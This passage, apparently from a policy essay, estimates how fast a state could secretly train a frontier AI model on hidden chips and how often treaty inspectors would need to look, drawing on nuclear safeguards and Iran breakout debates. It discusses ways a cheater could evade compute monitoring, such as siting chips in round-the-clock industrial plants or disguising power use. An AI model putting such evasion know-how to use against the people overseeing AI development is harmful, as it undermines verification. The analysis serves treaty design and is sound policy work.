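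*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among verification's main challenges. A government can prove that it trained a model by showing it to inspectors, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has no secret one. A verifier can still calculate the largest run that missing chips could have completed by assuming the best-case speed. Suppose 3,000 H100s went missing 90 days ago. At the best-case speed, their full 8-bit peak, they would have completed 4.6×10^25 FLOP, so the verifier can rule out any larger run on those chips. At the typical speed of an experienced team, they would have completed 8.3×10^24 FLOP, which is a better estimate but doesn't rule out a larger run.

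### A hidden project in a scenario

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. It recommends a course of action and then follows the consequences year by year, including a branch in which China secretly runs its own project.

The project's analysis of covert programmes starts by estimating the hidden stock of chips. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the deal competently. Under those assumptions, the forecasters estimate that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without leaving unambiguous evidence. They see an 80% chance that the true share lies within this range.

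The scenario's world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval would mean a stock of 200,000 to 2.8 million. The covert project in the China branch has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. Even the low end of the interval is 20 times the 10,000 chips in the earlier examples.

If the share is lognormal, the 80% interval corresponds to a 90% range of about a factor of 5.4 in each direction. If the 10,000-chip cheater's stock were this uncertain, chip stock would account for 67% of the variance in training time and utilization for only 5%. A verifier would then learn much more from a better chip count than from better data on utilization.

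Retellings of the scenario can omit the interval. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips and treats the other 1.5% as hidden. That 1.5% is just above the top of the 80% interval and six times the share in the China branch. Someone who read only the post would take a near-best case for the cheater to be the forecasters' main estimate.

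The same post reports that the hidden 1.5% would take "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an AI that could rapidly improve itself and give China a decisive advantage. That decade covers a whole research programme, with its experiments and successive models, rather than one training run. An experienced team with 500,000 H100s could complete the 5×10^25 FLOP run in a little over three days. In a decade it could perform 5.6×10^28 FLOP, more than a hundred times the compute of the largest current runs.

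The forecasters expect the covert project to be slow because it has so few chips. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, which is 200 times the hidden stock. If secret and open projects use their chips equally well, utilization cancels out. If the covert team gets 50% and the others 40%, the ratio falls from 200 to 160. The leakage of algorithms matters more than utilization, because a covert project can copy published methods but not chips. The scenario's governments therefore rely on more computation instead of new algorithms for much of their progress.

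The AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of winning at less than 10% in this branch and concludes that China would not find the attempt worthwhile. To win, the covert project has to both stay undetected and progress fast enough, and the single figure does not show which condition is the obstacle. A 9% chance could mean that the cheater has a 90% chance of escaping detection but only a 10% chance of being fast enough, or the reverse. If speed is the obstacle, the verifier depends on the cheater's lack of chips, and a breakthrough in algorithms could quickly remove that protection. If detection is the obstacle, the verifier depends on its own inspectors and intelligence services.

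Another objection, from a reader of the scenario, concerns the cheater's motives. If China values the deal mainly because it slows the United States, it might sign and run a covert project even with a low chance of winning. The 10% figure would still be correct, but it would no longer follow that China would not try.

The forecasters acknowledge that these estimates are weak. Larsen (2026) says in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. He also thinks more work could significantly improve the analysis. A range that combines several people's judgement can be useful, but a reader cannot recompute it as easily as Shavit's table.

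### An interval for the longest run

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than 8.6 months are not worth starting, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. This estimate concerns lawful developers, but it also limits how much time a verifier can hope for. The estimate does not require a utilization figure because it compares a run started now with one started later, and poor utilization would slow both equally.

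A simple version of the argument reproduces the central figure. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of T years has to start T years before that date, with older chips and methods. If the two together improve by a factor of g each year, the run's effective computation is proportional to:

T × g^(−T)

A longer run increases the first term and reduces the second, and their product is largest at T = 1 / ln g. Epoch AI's central inputs are a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and a 1.35-fold yearly gain in hardware performance per dollar. Multiplying them gives g = 4.05, so the best run length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

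Epoch AI calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling its data to estimate the uncertainty in each trend, then carrying that uncertainty through the model. It also publishes the input ranges, which are 2- to 6-fold for algorithms and 1.25- to 1.47-fold for hardware, so readers can check the interval against them. Combining the two slow ends gives 13.1 months, and combining the two fast ends gives 5.5 months.

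The upper result seems puzzling because combining the two slow ends should give a longer run than the 95th percentile, yet the published limit is 14.2 months. Rounding is a likely explanation. If algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year, which rounds to two, and hardware improves at its central rate, the best run length is about 14.4 months. Readers can check this by rerunning the calculations in the notebook Epoch AI provides.

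The interval determines the smallest hidden stock worth a verifier's search. An experienced team would need about 6,200 H100s to perform 5×10^25 FLOP within 8.6 months, about 3,800 within 14.2 months, or about 8,800 within 6.1 months. If the response takes 30 days, verifiers have at most about 232 days to detect the cheating, with a range of 156 to 402.

Epoch AI includes hardware progress in its calculation because a developer who buys chips now gives up the chance to buy better ones later. A cheater with a fixed hidden stock may not have that choice, in which case only algorithmic progress gives it a reason to wait. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the best length for a training run becomes 10.9 months. It is 17.3 months at twofold progress and 6.7 months at sixfold.

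Epoch AI's 90% interval accounts for uncertainty about the measured trends, but it also assumes that progress stays smooth and continues at historical rates, which a treaty is meant to change. If chips and algorithms together improved only 1.64-fold a year, the best length for a training run would be about two years. That is close to the 740 days that Parshall allows and well outside the interval.

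### The same speed under different percentages

The utilization assumptions in the treaty literature are closer than they look, because the percentages refer to different peaks. Shavit assumes 100% of the 16-bit peak, while Scher and colleagues assume 50% of the 8-bit peak and Parshall assumes 40% of it. In FLOP per second, all three exceed the best-case 8-bit estimate of 768 trillion and are more than twice the 356 trillion for an experienced team.

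| Estimate | Stated assumption | Speed per H100, in trillion FLOP/s | Main result | Range shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 100% of 16-bit peak | 1,000 | 771 inspections a year to catch a run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP among 100,000 chips | By run size and chip stock, not by speed |
| Scher and colleagues | 50% of 8-bit peak | 989 | 16 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in two years | None |
| Parshall | 40% of 8-bit peak, constant uptime | 792 | About 19,800 H100s for 10^27 FLOP in 740 days | By site size |
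| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Hidden share of the world's chips | Not part of the comparison | Less than 10% chance that a covert project succeeds | 0.1–1.4% for the hidden share (80%) |
| Epoch AI | Historical trends continue | Not needed | Longest sensible run is 8.6 months | 6.1–14.2 months (90%) |

The speeds these analysts assume therefore differ much less than their percentages do, so most of the differences between their results come from the FLOP target, the number of chips and the time allowed. Their agreement on speed is weak evidence that the speed is right, since none of the three derives it from a record of comparable runs.

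Readers can easily correct for a single assumed speed when the result changes in proportion to it. Anyone who thinks 35% of the 16-bit peak is more realistic can divide the draft treaty's two years by 0.35 and get 5.7 years. Shavit's inspections can be scaled almost as easily. Readers can make these corrections only because both proposals state their chip, number format and utilization.

Detection windows do not scale in proportion to training time, because the response time subtracted from it is fixed. If a cheater turned out to be half as fast as assumed, a 28.5-day window would grow to 87 days with a 30-day response time but to 117 days with a 60-day one. If an analyst publishes a window without the training time and response time behind it, readers cannot adjust it for a different speed.

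A scenario can show how the inputs depend on one another better than a single figure or an interval can. In *AI 2040*, for example, the size of the hidden stock depends on how early China starts diverting chips, and its usefulness depends on which algorithms leak. But each branch of a scenario uses only one set of values, and a vivid story about 500,000 chips can make that number seem more certain than the underlying interval justifies.

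Adding a second speed to a published estimate would take one more line. Scher and colleagues could have written that 16 H100s need at least 2.6 years to reach the prohibited threshold, and more than five years at typical utilization. Those two figures would have supported their argument for leaving small clusters unmonitored better than their single figure of two years does.

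## How nuclear arms control handled the same choice

Nuclear inspectors also had to decide how fast to assume a cheater could work. A country that secretly takes uranium or plutonium from a civilian programme needs time to turn it into a bomb, and inspectors have to notice the loss before it finishes. In 1977 an advisory group gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, a set of figures for planning inspections. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the group offered them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements, and the agency later included them in its *Safeguards Glossary*.

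### Conversion times and inspection intervals

The IAEA uses three measures to decide how often to inspect. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. Conversion time is how long the country would need to turn that material into finished metal parts. The timeliness goal is the longest the agency aims to let a diversion go undetected, and it determines the interval between inspections.

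The table gives the figures from the glossary's 2001 edition. Its last column shows the chance that an inspection happens before the parts are finished, if visits are as far apart as the goal allows and the diversion starts on a random day.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Chance of an inspection in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month | 23–33% |
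| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 23–70% |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months | 33–100% |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year | 25–100% |

For its conversion times, the IAEA assumes a well-prepared cheater that has already built every plant it needs, tested the processes on dummy parts, and made and tested the non-nuclear components. It does not count the time needed to transport the material or assemble the bomb. Cochran finds the 7–10 days for metal reasonable because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

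The timeliness goals are much less cautious. For three of the four classes, the goal is at or just above the slow end of the conversion range, and for metal it is at least three times the conversion time. A country that diverted metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. The goals also leave no time for a response. Cochran argues that even the one-month goal is too short for diplomacy to stop a bomb. Cochran also argues that inspections happen less often than the goals require because money is limited and member countries resist them.

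The IAEA's standard inspection plans treat every country as potentially well prepared because, according to the 2022 edition of its glossary, the agency cannot rule out the necessary capabilities in any country. But it has also moved towards plans for individual countries, which take account of their technical capabilities and their cooperation with inspectors. By 2001, it already allowed longer goals for detection time where it had concluded that a country had no undeclared nuclear material, so a country could earn less frequent inspections through evidence about its whole programme.

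### Iran's breakout time

Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme have argued about a quantity much closer to training time. Breakout time is how long a country would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that separate the rare uranium-235 from the more common uranium-238. In simplified form:

breakout time = W / (M × S)

- W is the work needed for one weapon, in separative work units (SWU).
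- M is the number of working centrifuges.
- S is the output of one centrifuge, in SWU per year.

W corresponds to the FLOP requirement and M to the number of chips, while S combines a machine's rated speed with its losses in practice. Cochran quotes an estimate that making 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. 5,000 centrifuges that each produce 1 SWU a year would need a year to do this.

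The starting stock matters because most of the work goes into the first stages of enrichment. In March 2015 the Washington Institute published breakout estimates that assumed Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, produced 1 SWU a year. With 9,000 machines, breakout would take six to seven months from natural uranium but three months from uranium already enriched to 3.5%. With all 18,000 of Iran's machines, it would take about three months from natural uranium and four to six weeks from the enriched uranium. The estimates therefore ranged from about one month to seven, even though they all assumed the same output per machine.

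### One year or four for the same plant

The main disagreement about Fordow, an underground Iranian enrichment plant that became public in September 2009, was over how much it could produce. Iran planned to install 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges there, and US officials said the plant was the right size for "a bomb or two a year". In November, Ivanka Barzashka and Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the plant would need four years to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium. A week later, in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article*, Albright and Brannan (2009) of the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group that tracks nuclear programmes, estimated about one year.

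*Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* (Barzashka and Oelrich, 2009) explains that the Federation's analysts calculated output from what inspectors had recorded at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Machines there averaged 0.44 SWU each per year, and the analysts expected Fordow to perform similarly at first. Albright and Brannan assumed 1.0–1.5 SWU for new machines, and the top of that range was close to Iran's stated goal. In *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow* (Albright and Brannan, 2009), they objected that an estimate based on past output ignores what Iran had learned at Natanz and would almost certainly be too low for the new plant.

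The two groups also disagreed about how many machines were working. Albright and Brannan pointed out that Natanz's daily production stayed constant between June and October 2009 while the number of machines reported as enriching fell from about 4,920 to 3,936. They inferred that many of the reported machines had been idle or broken, so the working ones must have produced more than the average suggested. Barzashka and Oelrich replied that using the lowest reported counts would raise their figure only to 0.47 SWU. The ISIS figures would require at least half of the machines that inspectors counted as operating to be idle. This uncertainty affected any estimate for a new plant with 3,000 working machines, but not Natanz's total output, which inspectors could measure.

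The next table applies different outputs to Fordow. It uses about 150 SWU per kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, the rate implied by Albright and Brannan's production figures, so 25 kg takes 3,750 SWU. This is less than the 5,000 SWU above because Albright and Brannan assumed that Iran had plenty of natural uranium and could save work by extracting less uranium-235 from each kilogram of it.

| Output per machine, in SWU a year | Basis | Time for 25 kg with 3,000 machines |
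|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | Barzashka and Oelrich, from inspectors' records for 2008–2009 | 2.8 years |
| 0.74 | Natanz in August 2011 | 1.7 years |
| 0.92 | Natanz in early 2010 | 1.4 years |
| 1.0–1.5 | Albright and Brannan's assumption for Fordow | 10–15 months |
| 2.0 | Earlier ISIS estimates, according to Barzashka and Oelrich | 7.5 months |

Most of the gap between the one-year and four-year estimates comes from output, and much of the rest comes from how thoroughly the plant extracts uranium-235. In a later article for Nuclear Engineering International, Barzashka and Oelrich gave 3.4 years instead of four, which fits a calculation that assumes the less thorough extraction they had inferred at Natanz.

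Later records from Natanz, published in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011), show that average output rose from about 0.5 SWU in mid-2009 to 0.92 in early 2010, then fell to 0.74 by August 2011. The Federation's analysts had underestimated how soon performance could improve, while ISIS had assumed an output that Natanz still had not sustained two years later. Learning may not explain all of the improvement, because the Stuxnet malware had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and Albright and Walrond suggest that the survivors were better machines to begin with.

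Estimates from before 2009 were further off. Barzashka and Oelrich found that published figures of 1.4–3 SWU were three to seven times the output Iran had achieved. Analysts had relied on similar foreign machines, anonymous officials and statements by the Iranian government, which had reason to exaggerate out of national pride.

### Twelve months or three under the 2015 agreement

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used breakout time as a target. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months, which the agreement would extend to at least a year. The agreement would cut Iran's installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, with 5,060 of those allowed to enrich uranium, and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg.

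Alan Kuperman, a critic of the agreement, argued in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges* that the true figure would be about three months. He reached it in three steps:

1. Iran would need 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27 kg, which cuts 12 months to six.
2. It would begin with part of its existing stock of nearly 20% enriched uranium, which cuts six months to four.
3. It would reinstall 1,000 faster centrifuges, the IR-2m model, from storage, which cuts four months to three.

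Kuperman called these assumptions more realistic than the official ones, but each favours Iran, and together they cut the official estimate to a quarter. Richard Nephew, a former US official, disputed them in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*. He argued that a country risking war for its first bomb would not gamble on a small design, and he expected the final agreement to restrict the enriched stock in every form. He also considered 1 SWU per IR-1 a reasonable average after eight years of operation. Reinstalling stored machines would take time, since Iran had installed only about 11,000 in its two fastest years, and inspectors would quickly notice the work.

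The stored IR-2m machines were the strongest part of Kuperman's case. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* calculates that when the agreement took effect in January 2016, Iran's breakout time was 12.4 months if it reinstalled only IR-1s, and seven to eight months if it also reinstalled the IR-2ms. They report that the US Department of Energy had assumed only IR-1s. The official one-year estimate was therefore reasonable for a breakout using only IR-1s, but a faster breakout was plausible. If governments had needed six months to respond, inspectors would have had about six months to detect a breakout under the official assumption, but only one or two months if Iran also used the IR-2ms.

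### A credible worst case

Albright and Burkhard call their figures a "credible worst-case estimate", meaning the shortest time Iran could realistically achieve. They allow for broken centrifuges and other inefficiencies, and reject the simplest textbook calculation because it assumes perfectly arranged centrifuges and so gives times too short for Iran. They leave out many other delays that Iran's programme has suffered, because Iran might avoid them next time. They argue that an average estimate would be too uncertain because the programme is changing and secretive. For AI training, the closest equivalent is the best utilization that documented runs support, rather than 100% of peak.

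Even a credible worst case depends on uncertain inputs. For February 2020, Albright and Burkhard estimate Iran's breakout time at 3.8 months, with a range from 3.1 to 4.6. Inspectors' public reports did not give the exact enrichment level of Iran's usable stock, so the short end is based on most of it being enriched to 4.5%, and the long end on 3.5%.

The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) puts Iran's breakout time, the time needed to produce enough material for a weapon, at three to six months as of June 2020. It warns that such estimates often rest on worst-case scenarios, but it mainly objects that people mistake breakout time for the time to a usable weapon. Former US officials estimated that building the weapon could take about another year, and one leaked Israeli assessment put the total at two years. Albright and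 Burkhard reply that this later work would be hard to detect, so enrichment is the last practical point at which to stop Iran. That is a good reason to measure breakout time, but it does not justify telling the public that Iran is three months from a bomb.

An inspected country has its own reasons to prefer estimates that make breakout look slow. Albright and Stricker, in *Iranian Breakout Study Drastically Overestimates Time to Nuclear Weapon*, dispute an apparently quasi-official Iranian study that estimated breakout would take at least 18 months.

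### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, during negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have checked suspicious tremors, because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections also gave the inspecting country a chance to spy. No physical calculation could determine the right number, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that both proposals were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

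The choice between three and seven inspections depended on how many tests a cheater needed and how much risk of being caught would deter it, which seismology could not determine. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 ambiguous events a year and inspectors visited some of them at random. If one event was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 50% and 81%.

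The two sides also disagreed about other matters, including inspection procedures, and never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

Assumptions about the cheater's skill influenced the American debate over a test ban. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley describes how opponents of a ban assumed conditions that made this easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work. The technique was real, but an opponent who treated any possible evasion as unacceptable could reject any proposed number of inspections.

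### Where the comparison with AI fails

The amount of material needed for a bomb is known far more precisely than the FLOP needed for a dangerous model, because it depends on physics and bomb design, and countries with nuclear weapons have tested many designs. There is still some dispute. Cochran cites a proposal to cut the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. But the IAEA's figures were the same in 2022 as in 2001, while the FLOP requirement keeps falling as training methods improve.

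Iran's breakout time has also fallen, but more slowly than the time needed for a given AI training run. The essay *Coming Up Short* uses a simple model to compare breakout time under the 2015 limits then and now. Iran's newer centrifuges produce about 6 SWU a year each, and it has shown that it can install them about three times as fast as the model assumes for 2015. Breakout would now take four to five months instead of about a year. That change took roughly a decade, while algorithmic progress of threefold a year would shorten a training run by as much within a year.

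Inspectors also knew much more about Iran's centrifuges than a verifier would know about hidden chips. The IAEA accepts that enrichment capacity is commercially sensitive, so inspectors did not measure output per machine directly. But they recorded how much uranium entered and left Natanz, how enriched it was and how many machines were operating, so outsiders could calculate an average. An AI verifier could collect similar records from declared data centres. The Fordow dispute suggests caution in applying such records to a secret site, because output per machine at Natanz nearly doubled in less than a year.

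The IAEA's timeliness goals apply to material that a country has declared, so inspectors can discover that some is missing. Hidden chips are more like a secret enrichment plant. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an early inspection system focused on declared sites repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones, although other countries discovered the weapons programmes, or the states running them gave them up, before any produced a bomb. More frequent visits to declared data centres would not find chips hidden elsewhere either.

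Even declared chips would allow a much faster breakout than declared centrifuges. Suppose a country kept a million H100s for permitted work, then expelled the inspectors and began a run of 5×10^25 FLOP. The run would take about 39 hours at an experienced team's typical speed, or 18 hours at the best-case speed. To make it take a year, the breakout time the 2015 agreement set for enrichment, a treaty would have to limit the country to about 4,500 H100s under the typical assumption or 2,100 under the best-case one.

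## The arguments for each assumption

Assuming best-case instead of typical utilization could more than halve the number of chips that a treaty lets a country keep. The arguments for the best-case assumption concern the cheater's staff, the harm from detecting a training run too late, and the physical limits of chips. The arguments for the typical assumption concern the burdens of secrecy, the rarity of perfect cheaters, the side effects of strict inspection, and deterrence.

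### The case for the best-case assumption

**A state can hire the best engineers.** A government willing to break a treaty to get a dangerous model can pay people who have run large clusters. Much of the gap between 20% and 40% utilization comes from experience and tuning, which these engineers can provide.

But hiring leaves traces. If a dozen specialists in large training runs left their jobs and stopped publishing, an intelligence agency might notice. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, five would protect whistleblowers, four would use interviews or informants, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work as three of six largely independent ways to verify compliance, but cautions that whistleblowing programmes depend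 on how many accomplices the cheater has and how loyal they are. A large team of experts would therefore be fast but easier to expose.

The team may not have to be large, though. Parshall estimates that one or two technicians could maintain 130 hidden sites of 16 chips each, although electricians and internet providers might also notice something odd. A state could also reassign engineers who already hold security clearances. A verifier therefore can't assume that a major power's covert team will be weak. This supports planning for the best utilization that real teams have achieved, but not for 100%, since even good engineers face limits on memory and link speed. The argument is less convincing for a country with no large AI developers of its own.

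**Finding the run too late does far more harm than inspecting too often.** Scher and colleagues propose a low FLOP limit for the same reason. Extra inspections can also be fairly cheap. Parshall estimates that a cheater in the United States running at close to the best-case speed would need about 131 hidden sites of 16 chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and that 2,649 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. At an experienced team's typical speed, the cheater would need about 290 sites, and about 1,200 inspections a year would be enough. The difference of roughly 1,450 inspections is about 5% of the 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency carries out each year.

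One objection is that this argument has no stopping point. If late detection is always the worse error, weekly inspections are better than monthly ones, and daily inspections are better still. Another is that inspections do harm beyond their expense. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A government that finds the inspections intolerable may also leave the treaty. These objections are reasons for the verifier to weigh the harm of late detection against the harm of inspections instead of assuming that one is always worse, but they are not evidence that the cheater is slow.

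**Utilization has a ceiling.** A verifier can assume the full 16-bit peak without knowing anything about the cheater's skill, and it will overestimate a good 16-bit team's speed by a known factor of between two and three. A typical figure for a particular country requires data on how efficiently that country trains its models, which the country may want to keep secret. Daley points out that inspectors who study utilization and network traffic could learn how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable work.

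The known factor applies to the training time, however, and the effect on the detection window is much larger because the response time is fixed. The ceiling also depends on the number format. Nobody can yet reliably calculate how fast a given run could go below that ceiling, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the optimal utilization for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem.

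A verifier can deal with most of this by stating the number format and publishing the training time and response time separately. But the ceiling limits only how fast the chips work, so a cheater could still finish sooner if the run needs less computation than the verifier assumed.

### The case for the typical assumption

**Secrecy slows work.** In the tests reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the most effective disguise required 93% more computation. Parshall notes that most businesses close at night, so their average electricity use is only about half of their peak, while a training site runs around the clock. A cheater who hid chips in an ordinary business and trained only during business hours would halve the effective number of chips. Repairs can also reveal a site, because its power use drops when chips fail and jumps when they return.

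A cheater faces these drawbacks only if it chooses those hiding places. A site inside a steel mill that runs all night, or one with its own generator in a closed military area, could avoid most of them. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to expect the average covert run to be slow, but a well-placed one could still be fast.

**Few cheaters would achieve the best case.** In the main example, a run with every input at its best case takes 40 days, and only about 1 run in 90 would be that fast. Verifiers who plan for such a run take on a burden every year to guard against a rare event.

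However, the parties who decide to cheat are not a random sample. A state that expects to need two months may be more likely to try than one that expects to need two years. If only parties with a training time of 90 days or less cheated, and all of them knew their training time in advance, 1 attempted run in 11 would take 40 days or less. That is an upper estimate of the effect, because cheaters don't know the FLOP requirement either, which accounts for 85% of the variance. They can judge their own engineering much better than they can judge how much computation a dangerous model needs. Fast cheaters are therefore more common than 1 in 90 among actual violators, but probably not eight times as common.

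**Assuming a short window can rule out a workable treaty.** The less time a rival needs to catch up, the more monitoring the parties have to fund and tolerate. In Gan's model, deterring a rival that can catch up in 4.4 months takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring one that needs 12. Monitoring reduces what the countries gain by cooperating, and in his example cooperation stops being worthwhile if the rival can catch up in less than 6.89 months. An analyst who assumed six months instead of 12 would therefore conclude from the start that the agreement wasn't worthwhile.

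More inspections also produce more false alarms. Inspection games are mathematical models of a contest between an inspector and a possible violator. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes versions that include false alarms and missed violations. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 candidate sites and wrongly report hidden chips on one visit in 1,000. Visiting each site every 90 days would cause about four false alarms a year, and visiting every 30 days would cause about 12. If there were a 10% chance each year that one site held a hidden run, and inspectors always found it, about one alarm in 40 would be genuine on the 90-day schedule and one in 120 on the 30-day schedule. A second visit could rule out most false alarms, but it would add to the response time.

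Daley describes a cycle that can follow when a government fears spying. The government restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires still more intrusive inspection. He warns that some technical demands would be attempts to kill the agreement. Anyone attempting this could insist that verifiers assume perfect chips and perfect engineers.

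But assuming a slower cheater does not make a treaty safer. If a plausible cheater could finish before anyone stopped it, the parties need to know that before they sign. Cautious assumptions also don't always make a treaty look unverifiable. *Verification for International AI Governance* uses pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement, including rules on AI development in data centres within a few years. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a secret project would take more than a decade, even assuming that China hides as many chips as it can. The risk of making a treaty look unverifiable is a good reason to rule out impossible cheaters, but not plausible ones that are fast.

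**Deterrence depends on what the cheater expects.** Inspections can work by discouraging a run as well as by stopping it. A party decides whether to cheat on the basis of its own forecast, which includes the delays its engineers expect. Parshall gives the condition under which a rational party would cheat:

P < gain / (gain + penalty)

P is the chance of being caught, the gain is what the party wins if it escapes, and the penalty is what it loses if it is caught. The table applies this to random visits 90 days apart on average, with a 30-day response. Under that schedule, inspectors stop a 162.5-day run 77% of the time and a 58.5-day run 27% of the time.

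| Penalty compared with the gain | Chance of being caught needed to deter | Party that expects to need 162.5 days | Party that expects to need 58.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | Cheats | Cheats |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | Deterred | Cheats |
| Three times the gain | 25% | Deterred | Narrowly deterred |

The same inspections can therefore deter an ordinary team but not an excellent one. In the last row, the size of the penalty matters more than the cheater's speed.

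Deterrence fails if the party is overconfident or desperate. Shavit's scheme assumes an opponent that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant, but a government that expected to win might not care about appearances. The gain from cheating can also depend on how quickly the other side detects it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers security features built into chips, argues that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first party to defect the smallest advantage. If the other side can detect a violation almost immediately, the defector may have only hours to do something decisive. Slower detection gives the defector time to gain more, so a given penalty deters less.

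Deterrence is also a lower standard than prevention. When the penalty equals the gain, a 50% chance of being caught is enough to deter a rational party, but a party that cheats anyway succeeds half the time. A verifier that relies on deterrence needs a backup plan in case a party miscalculates and cheats.

### Weighing the two errors

The verifier can compare the cost of late detection with the cost of frequent inspection if it has a probability distribution for the training time. Let D be the total allowance, meaning the days the verifier allows itself for detection and response together. Three other quantities determine the best choice:

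- L is the loss if the run finishes before the verifier stops it, multiplied by the chance that anybody attempts the run.
- s is the saving from allowing one more day.
- f(D) is the probability density of the training time at D days, which is roughly the chance that a run finishes on that particular day.

If F(D) is the chance that the run takes D days or less, the expected cost is L·F(D) − s·D. An extra day adds L·f(D) to the expected loss and saves s, so the best allowance satisfies:

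L·f(D) = s

The equation usually has two solutions, one on each side of the most likely training time. The verifier needs the one where f is still rising, because the other is a local maximum of the cost. At the solution the verifier needs, shortening the allowance gives up more in savings than it removes in risk, and lengthening it adds more risk than it saves.

In the main example, with 10,000 H100s, 16-bit training and a median of 210 days, the results are:

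| Saving from one more day (s) | Best total allowance (D) | Chance that the run finishes first | Window after a 30-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 of L | 18 days | 0.04% | none |
| 1/2,000 of L | 30 days | 0.4% | none |
| 1/1,000 of L | 40 days | 1.1% | 10 days |
| 1/500 of L | 59 days | 4% | 29 days |

The third row gives the same 40 days as the stacked best case, and the fourth almost matches the 58.5 days at full 16-bit peak. Both figures can therefore be sensible planning values even though few cheaters would be that fast. The verifier plans for them because a finished run is much worse than a day of inspections.

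Allowing far too much time is worse than allowing too little. If s is 1/1,000 of L, allowing 58.5 days instead of 40 raises the verifier's expected loss by about 1% of L, and allowing only 20 days raises it by about the same amount. But if the verifier uses the experienced team's 162.5 days, the run has a 36% chance of finishing first, and the expected loss rises by 23% of L.

This result depends on the size of s, which includes more than inspectors' pay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody attempts a secret run, and the collapse of the treaty would do as much harm as a finished run. L is then a tenth of that harm. An extra day is worth 1/1,000 of L if it raises the treaty's chance of survival by just 0.01 percentage points. If it raises that chance by 0.04 points, s is 1/250 of L. L·f(D) never gets that high, so the equation has no solution, and each extra day is worth more than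 the risk it adds. The claim that late detection is far worse therefore holds only if strict inspections are unlikely to drive parties out of the treaty.

The value of an extra day also falls as visits become less frequent. Adding one day to the interval saves more than three visits a year at a site that inspectors visit every 10 days, but only a tenth of a visit at one they visit every 60 days. The table treats s as constant, which is reasonable for small changes. But over several years, a constant saving would add up to more than L and make it seem best to stop inspecting.

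Another simplification is that the loss occurs all at once when training ends. Shavit notes that a violation of less than twice the limit may matter little, because models improve slowly with extra computation. By the same reasoning, a model that has had most of its training may be nearly as dangerous as a finished one, and the cheater could keep a copy after inspectors seize the chips. If half the planned computation were enough to cause the full loss, the best allowance when s is 1/1,000 of L would fall from 40 days to 15.

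### When no distribution can be trusted

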